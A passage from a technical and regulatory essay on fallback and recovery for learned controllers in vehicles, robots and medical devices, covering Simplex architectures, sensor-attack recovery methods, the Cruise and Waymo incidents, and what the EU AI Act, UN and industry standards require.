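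Unlike the recovery formula of Chen and colleagues, this definition sets no minimum duration, so the fallback may have to take over from the learned controller every few seconds. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues make these takeovers less frequent by retraining the learned controller during operation, after it has issued a potentially unsafe command. They tried this on a rover and an artificial pancreas. The Simplex proof still holds after retraining because it does not depend on the network.

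The risk level can also be low while the original fault remains. Suppose the fallback returns the lane-keeping vehicle to the lane centre while the main camera is still frozen. The vehicle's position is now safe, but it will start to drift again if the learned controller takes over. The rule for handing back control should therefore require both a safe position and evidence that the failed component works.

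### "The fallback is verified, so the system is safe"

This argument overlooks the assumptions of the proof, and there are at least three common ways to break them.

The two controllers may depend on the same sensor. Suppose the braking vehicle's distance sensor freezes at 50 m. At 10 m/s the decision module requires at least 13 m of clearance, but the sensor keeps reporting 50 m, so the module never switches to the fallback. After five seconds the vehicle hits the obstacle at full speed, even though its brake was verified. The fallback here needs no sensor, but a fallback that steers does. The decision module or its monitor therefore needs at least one source of information that doesn't fail together with the learned controller's sources.

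The alarm may come too late. If the vehicle needs 13 m to stop and the alarm comes half a second late, only 8 m remain. The reaction takes 3 m of that, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. *RISK* (2026), a method for auditing industrial control systems, classes a recovery as infeasible if, as here, the system breaks a constraint before the recovery meant to restore it is complete. A failure that is easier to overlook is an unsafe recovery, in which the procedure breaks a second constraint on the way, for example by draining an overfull tank into one that then overflows.

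An aircraft may also have no safe state to stop in. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives Auto GCAS as its example of an aircraft fallback. Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground by rolling the aircraft and pulling it up in a fixed manoeuvre, but someone or something must still fly the aircraft afterwards. A fallback that holds altitude works only while the fuel lasts, so "safe forever" has to mean "safe until landing", and every state in the recoverable set must have a runway within reach.

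*SCRAMPPI* (2026) describes a planner that checks in advance that the vehicle can still reach a chosen safe set within a fixed time. If recovery starts, that time counts down without restarting at each control update. Otherwise, a vehicle with a 10 s limit could remain 10 s away from safety indefinitely.

### Recovery without the lost sensor

Some systems lose a sensor that the fallback controller can't replace. The survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) distinguishes shallow recovery from deep recovery. Shallow recovery replaces the faulty reading with an estimate and keeps the ordinary controller, while deep recovery uses a dedicated recovery controller. Shallow recovery is simpler, but the ordinary controller was not designed to work from an estimate that gets steadily worse.

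A leading study of deep recovery is Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, from 2020. It assumes that a separate detector raises the alarm and reports when the bad data began. The method then has four parts:

1. During normal operation, store recent state estimates and commands. Treat the newest data as untrustworthy until enough time has passed for the detector to have noticed a problem.
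2. After an alarm, discard the bad data. Start from the last trusted state and use a linear model and the recorded commands to calculate where the system could be now. The result is a set of states, because the model may be wrong by up to ε at each step.
3. Calculate the earliest time at which the system could reach an unsafe state. This is the deadline.
4. Use linear programming to find a sequence of commands that takes every state in the set to a target region before the deadline and avoids unsafe states on the way.

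In the lane-keeping example, suppose the vehicle was at the lane centre in the last trusted state, with its heading off by 0.05 rad, and the model's error grows by at most 0.02 m every 0.1 s. If the alarm comes after 1 s, the vehicle is 0.5 m from the centre, give or take 0.2 m. The handover adds 0.2 s of drift, and steering back takes 1.2 s. At 2.4 s the vehicle should be at the centre again, give or take 0.48 m.

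The uncertainty keeps growing because no new measurement corrects it. After 5 s it reaches 1 m, and there is no longer a guarantee that the vehicle is in its lane. After 10 s there is no guarantee that it is within the 2 m hard limit either. At 10 m/s the vehicle can stop in 2 s with ordinary braking, so it has time to stop, but not to finish its journey without new measurements.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five system models with three kinds of corrupted data. They guarantee that a computed recovery will work only if the system applies it immediately after detection, the estimate of when the bad data began is good, and the model's error stays within ε. They don't guarantee that a recovery exists. The linear program has no solution if the set of possible states is too large or the deadline is too close. It may also have none when a recovery does exist, because it is a stricter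 version of the problem, used to save time.

Later work addresses some of these limits. *Real-Time Data-Predictive Attack-Recovery for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues) covers nonlinear systems and also requires the system to stay in the target region for a set period. Reaching the target in time can't be guaranteed when random disturbances are unbounded, so *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Burbano and colleagues) maximises the probability of doing so.

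*Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, is a closer successor to the 2020 study and adjusts the alarm threshold to leave enough time for recovery. At every step, a program calculates how many further steps could pass with recovery still possible. The threshold rises when this window is longer than a preset number *K*, which reduces false alarms, and falls as the window shrinks towards *K*. In the lane-keeping vehicle, the detector would tolerate large discrepancies at the lane centre but only very small ones when the vehicle is already 0.6 m out and drifting. Xu and colleagues tested the detector in simulations and on a physical testbed. Their guarantee requires a linear model and bounded disturbances, and the calculation has to finish within one control step.

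A recovery can also succeed without identifying which sensor is wrong. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) finds all states consistent with the data and looks for a command that is safe in every one of them. Suppose one sensor places the vehicle at the lane centre and another places it 0.9 m to the right. Moving the vehicle 0.45 m to the left leaves it within 0.45 m of the centre in both cases. If the two possible positions are instead 0.9 m to the left and 0.9 m to the right, and wind can move the vehicle another 0.2 m, no command is safe in both cases when the vehicle must stay less than 1.1 m from the centre.

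Beyond vehicle control, *MDRC* (2026) reconstructs missing detector readings for traffic lights. In a test on morning-peak data from a real intersection, with half of the detector channels unavailable, MDRC filled in the missing readings and passed the result to an unchanged control program. In this shallow form of recovery, a conventional signal controller still enforced the permitted phases and timings, so a bad reconstruction should mainly delay drivers.

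### Learned repair and adaptation

Calculating a recovery requires a model of the system, which engineers may not have for a robot that handles objects. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) trains a neural network to predict whether an action will lead to success and uses the same network to repair the action.

The training data for MORTAR's network consisted of 5,000 runs of 300 steps for each task and controller, with noise added to the actions so that enough runs failed. Each step was labeled with the signal temporal logic score of the whole run. In operation, the network predicts this score for each proposed action. If the prediction is negative, MORTAR adjusts the action up to three times, each time by a small amount in the direction that raises the prediction, and keeps the result within the range of actions seen in training.

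The experiments used a simulated robot arm and controllers trained with two methods, PPO and TRPO. The table shows some of the success rates, where "strict" means a smaller permitted error.

| Task | Training method | Without repair | With MORTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole | PPO | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Peg in hole | TRPO | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Cube stacking, strict | PPO | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Ball balancing, strict | PPO | 0.21 | 0.29 |
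| Ball balancing | TRPO | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Most tasks improved slightly. The last row is puzzling because repair apparently made a perfect controller worse, while another table in the same paper lists 1.00 for what seems to be the same test. MORTAR added an average of 1.3 ms per step, a small delay for a robot that acts 60 times a second.

MORTAR does not guarantee safety. Its network was wrong on 6% to 17% of the test data, and an unsafe action that it approves is not repaired. Wang and colleagues took the repair method from research on adversarial examples, which uses it to find small changes that cause a network to make errors. The method may therefore find an action that the network rates highly but that is no safer than the original. A separate check, such as a recoverable set, could catch this, but would again require a model.

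Engineers can prove that an adaptive controller will return a system to safe operation if they know the form of the system's equations and only some of the numbers in them are unknown, as when damage has weakened a motor by an unknown amount. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) proves an upper bound on recovery time for such systems. In a simulation that started outside the safe set, the adaptive controller returned in 0.528 s, within the proved bound of 2.324 s. A naive version without a safety margin entered the safe set after 0.707 s, then left it and did not return. The proof doesn't cover damage that changes the form of the equations, such as a wheel falling off.

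Learned recovery for machines that become unstable or enter unfamiliar situations has mostly empirical support, and the tests often leave out part of the problem. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) studies robots that return to a familiar situation after a failure. Its main tests tell the robot when to start recovering, so they exclude the delay in detecting the failure. *Race to Recovery* (2026) trains a controller to catch a skidding car and counts the car as recovered when its state enters a region from which the ordinary controller could take over. That is a sensible condition for handing back control, but the physical vehicle came to a full stop whether recovery succeeded or failed, so the handover was not tested. The simulations covered 294 starting states, and the physical tests covered three.

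*CRRL* (2026) trains a simulated car to free itself after a collision, after leaving the road or after standing still too long. Any collision immediately triggers a recovery manoeuvre. If the car is almost stationary, the program chooses among six actions, three forwards and three backwards. It has no option to stay still, but this does no harm in a simulator.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

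On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order of 24 October, it then tried to pull over while she was underneath. It travelled about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) before it stopped again.

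Cruise said that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, and that the car was supposed to leave the traffic lane after a collision of that kind. The technical review that Cruise published in January 2024 found that a side camera still showed the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not track them.

In the terms of *RISK*, this recovery was unsafe. Its target was to clear the lane, and it had no effective second constraint to protect a person in contact with the car. Let *c* be true from the moment the car stops after a collision until someone or something confirms that nobody is under or against it. The missing hard limit is then

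$$G(c \rightarrow v = 0)$$

The rule has to keep the car stationary after any collision until somebody confirms that it is safe to move. A rule such as "stay still after hitting a pedestrian" would not have helped, because the car had not recognised that it had hit one. Under the stricter rule, a car that has only scraped its bumper will block a lane until somebody checks it, and another vehicle might run into it. Cruise accepted some of these drawbacks in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after certain collisions.

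The car should not have attempted to pull over. A proof that the manoeuvre reaches the kerb within a given time would not have exposed this problem, because it would have shown only that the car could complete the manoeuvre.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee for confirmation first. Waymo reported a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a sudden rise in confirmation requests, creating a backlog that delayed some answers, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

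Stopping to ask an employee for help is a reasonable fallback for one car, and a stationary car is usually within its hard limits. But the requirements lacked a recoverable requirement with a deadline, under which a car that stops in a traffic lane must move on or leave the lane within a set time, even if no employee answers. If the requirement doesn't cover unanswered requests, the deadline depends on how many employees are free.

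In a hypothetical example, ten employees who each need 30 s per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If a power cut produces 50 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another 15 minutes. Tests of individual cars wouldn't reveal this delay, because a lone request takes only 30 s.

The deadline must therefore be paired with a fleet-wide limit on how many cars may depend on the same employees at once. Above that limit, cars would need a second fallback that works without an answer, such as treating the junction as a four-way stop and proceeding when it is clear, or parking before they reach it. Waymo announced an update along these lines, which gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This would shorten the queue by reducing requests, but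 crossing without confirmation also removes a check, so the update needs separate evidence that the cars judge such junctions correctly.

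## What laws and standards require

Waymo's requirements lacked a limit on how long a car may stand in a traffic lane. The company, an industry standard or the law could set one. Most current rules leave such limits to the manufacturer, which must choose a level of safety, justify it and show that the product reaches it.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many AI components whose failure could injure someone. Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of these systems. The Act applies directly to medical devices, so a good test case is an insulin pump whose learned controller sets doses based on readings from a glucose sensor.

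Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of all three properties and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. The consistency requirement is more definite, and a pump that doses less accurately after a software update would probably breach it. Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but places no duty on the manufacturer.

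Article 15, paragraph 3 requires the manufacturer to declare the pump's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. This is the closest the article comes to requiring a stated assumption, but the manufacturer chooses the metric. If a glucose estimate is exact 99 times out of 100 and wrong by 5 mmol/L once, its average error is only 0.05 mmol/L. A proof that the pump never overdoses the patient needs a bound on the largest error, which an average doesn't provide. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness. That would cover a sensor that misreads during exercise, but not a failure that nobody foresaw.

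Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. The summary in *Article 15*, the European Commission's online edition of the text, omits "as possible" but isn't legally binding. The paragraph covers a broad range of failures but sets no hard limit, permitted loss or recovery time. If one pump detects a frozen sensor in ten minutes and another takes two hours, both manufacturers can claim that was the fastest their hardware allowed.

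The paragraph adds that technical redundancy may provide robustness and may include backup or fail-safe plans, so neither redundancy nor these plans are compulsory. It also doesn't require a backup to be independent of the main controller or specify which state counts as safe, which for an insulin pump can't simply be "off".

The rest of paragraph 4 concerns systems that continue to learn during use. Their developers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A closed-loop insulin pump's doses always influence its later glucose readings, but this requirement doesn't apply if the controller's weights stay fixed.

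Paragraph 5 of Article 15, which covers attacks, is more specific. It requires manufacturers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks such as manipulated training data or inputs designed to mislead the model. Article 15 does not mention detection anywhere else. A misleading glucose reading therefore falls under a more detailed duty if an attacker designed it than if a software bug produced it, although the danger to the patient is the same.

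A developer could turn paragraph 4 into a requirement that a test can refute. Doctors usually regard glucose below 3.9 mmol/L as low and below 3.0 mmol/L as seriously low. Using the recovery formula of Chen and colleagues, with glucose *g* in mmol/L and times in minutes, the requirement might be

$$G(g \ge 3.0) \;\wedge\; G\big(g < 3.9 \rightarrow R_{30,120}(g \ge 3.9)\big)$$

A formal requirement could state that, under specified assumptions about meals and exercise, glucose must never fall below 3.0 mmol/L, and that after any fall below 3.9 mmol/L it must return to at least that level within half an hour and stay there for two hours. Article 15 of the EU AI Act allows such a requirement but doesn't mandate it. Legal scholars are also trying to make the duty more precise. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests for what counts as appropriate,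 state-of-the-art risk mitigation.

### Application dates and delayed standards

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity;
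- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. A type of insulin pump already on the market before August 2028 may stay on sale without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The recital explaining this exemption doesn't mention retraining, although retraining may change a pump's behaviour more than a new casing would.

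The postponement was partly due to delays in preparing harmonised standards. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it complies with the corresponding legal duty. These standards would be the natural place to define "appropriate". In July 2026 the Omnibus still described them as delayed, and it required the Commission to request further standards covering the Act and the product laws together. Once published, the standards may contain procedures for choosing thresholds instead of the thresholds themselves.

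### Products with their own laws

Among the products covered by Annex I, Article 15 applies directly only to those under the laws in Section A. Vehicles and aircraft are in Section B, and the Omnibus moved machinery there too. The Act's requirements apply to these products only through the laws that regulate them.

For machinery, such as the robot arm next to the factory walkway, the Commission must add health and safety requirements that reflect Article 15 and several related duties. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules, and the Act contains a similar instruction for vehicles. The Commission therefore has more freedom with aviation and vehicles than with machinery.

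Under the Omnibus, the Act's definition of "safety component" covers an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A Simplex architecture has a verified fallback meant to prevent that danger if the learned controller fails, so a manufacturer might argue that the controller isn't a safety component. That argument would depend on the fallback's assumptions, including timely detection, and the definition doesn't settle whether a regulator should accept it.

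### The UN rules on automated driving

The UNECE adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel global technical regulation serves countries with other certification systems, including the United States. The January draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

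The main evidence is a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles after sale (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

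A vehicle that can't continue safely must reach a mitigated risk condition, the successor to the "minimal risk condition" of earlier rules. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the performance requirements specify when the vehicle must do this, but not how it must do so or what state it must end in. The vehicle would normally stop completely with its parking brake on, for example in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. A finite recording can't show that a vehicle violated a requirement to "eventually stop", so the safety case has to supply a deadline.

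In April 2026, the engineering organisation SAE pointed out a gap in reporting. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises its proposal: manufacturers must report a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition, but not a conflict on the way there or a stop in an unsafe location, which the regulation doesn't define. However, another SAE proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), describes a duty to aim for a safe location when a vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian also ended at a standstill, so by SAE's reading this reporting rule would not have covered the incident, though her injury would presumably have required a report on other grounds.

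An older UN regulation, No. 157, contains more numbers because it covers a narrower task, automated lane keeping. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least 10 s after the request before starting a controlled stop, unless there is a severe failure. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The wait gives the driver time to react and the braking limit protects the traffic behind, but neither sets a deadline for recovery. If its camera froze, the lane-keeping vehicle would drift 5 m sideways in those 10 s, so it needs either the exception for severe failures or another way to find the lane.

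China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that if a human fallback user fails to take over, the system must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes. China's representative at the UN said the national rules are more detailed than the UN draft they are based on.

### Aviation and automotive standards

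The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in NPA 2025-07, designed to correspond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is a generic framework. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to individual areas of aviation.

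Under EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, applicants define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and then provide evidence about the data, the training process and the trained model. If this evidence leaves too much risk, they add another layer of protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. This combines Bloomfield and Rushby's two perspectives, assuring the learned component and guarding it.

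ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard whose 2021 edition covers aircraft systems with complex functions, describes run-time assurance, aviation's version of the Simplex architecture. The fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function, must take over before the aircraft crosses a safety boundary. The applicant determines the boundary, and a safety assessment determines how strong the evidence for each component must be. The boundary also limits how late a problem can be detected, and this deadline must allow for the pilot's reaction time if a pilot serves as the recovery function.

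For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends existing safety standards to AI components. Developers derive the component's requirements from those of the whole vehicle, specify the inputs it must handle, and build an assurance argument from analysis, tests and measures taken during operation. For the lane-keeping vehicle, they could work backwards from the 1 m band to a bound on the network's error, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did to derive an assumption for the taxiing aircraft. The specification is voluntary and sets no common value for that bound.

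| Rule | Must assumptions be stated? | Is recovery required? | Deadline or permitted depth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Partly: accuracy and, through Article 13, known circumstances that affect it | Resilience "as possible"; backup optional | None | Technical documentation and conformity assessment |
| UN rules on automated driving | Yes: the operational design domain | To a mitigated risk condition, not to normal service | No common figure; left to the safety case | Audited safety management, safety case, confirmatory tests, monitoring in service |
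| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Yes: the operational design domain | Only if the remaining risk calls for a backup | No common figure | Evidence on data, training and model, plus a safety assessment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes: the inputs the component must handle | Depends on the vehicle's safety requirements | Derived by the developer | Assurance argument based on analysis and tests |
| ASTM F3269 | Yes: the safe boundary and the situations covered | Yes: a recovery function must take over | Boundary set by the applicant, which implies a deadline | Assurance of the monitor, switch and recovery function |

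### Should the rules contain numbers?

Systems differ so much that a single number would often be wrong. The lane-keeping vehicle's detection deadline falls from 3.8 s to about 1.1 s when its speed triples. A legal limit of 3 s for every vehicle would be too lax on a motorway, while a 1 s limit might needlessly ban a slow delivery cart. Manufacturers may also optimise for a published test and neglect situations outside it. Regulators can add numbers later, when they have more experience. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA regards the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

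However, a test can't show that a manufacturer has missed a limit it never set. Suppose a car takes 40 s to leave a traffic lane after a failure. Without a limit set beforehand, the manufacturer can call 40 s the best that the car's sensors allow, so a poorly equipped car would have to meet a weaker requirement than a well-equipped one. To argue that the car should have had better sensors, a regulator would have to argue about cost, and Article 15 doesn't specify how much a manufacturer must spend. Monitoring after sale would show how long recoveries took but not whether that was too long.

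The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Its original text suggests an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure. By the even-odds rule of Bloomfield and Rushby, showing this through testing alone would take a thousand vehicles more than a year of continuous driving. The target also doesn't measure how long a car blocks a lane after a failure, or how far it leaves its own lane.

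Regulators could instead specify what manufacturers must declare and let them choose the values, as Article 15 already does for accuracy. Before testing, the manufacturer would declare which failures the system recovers from, its hard limit and its longest recovery time. The manufacturer could choose a generous value, such as ten minutes to clear a traffic lane, but a city could compare that with a competitor's 20 seconds before allowing the cars on its streets. A single recorded recovery of eleven minutes would also prove the declaration false.
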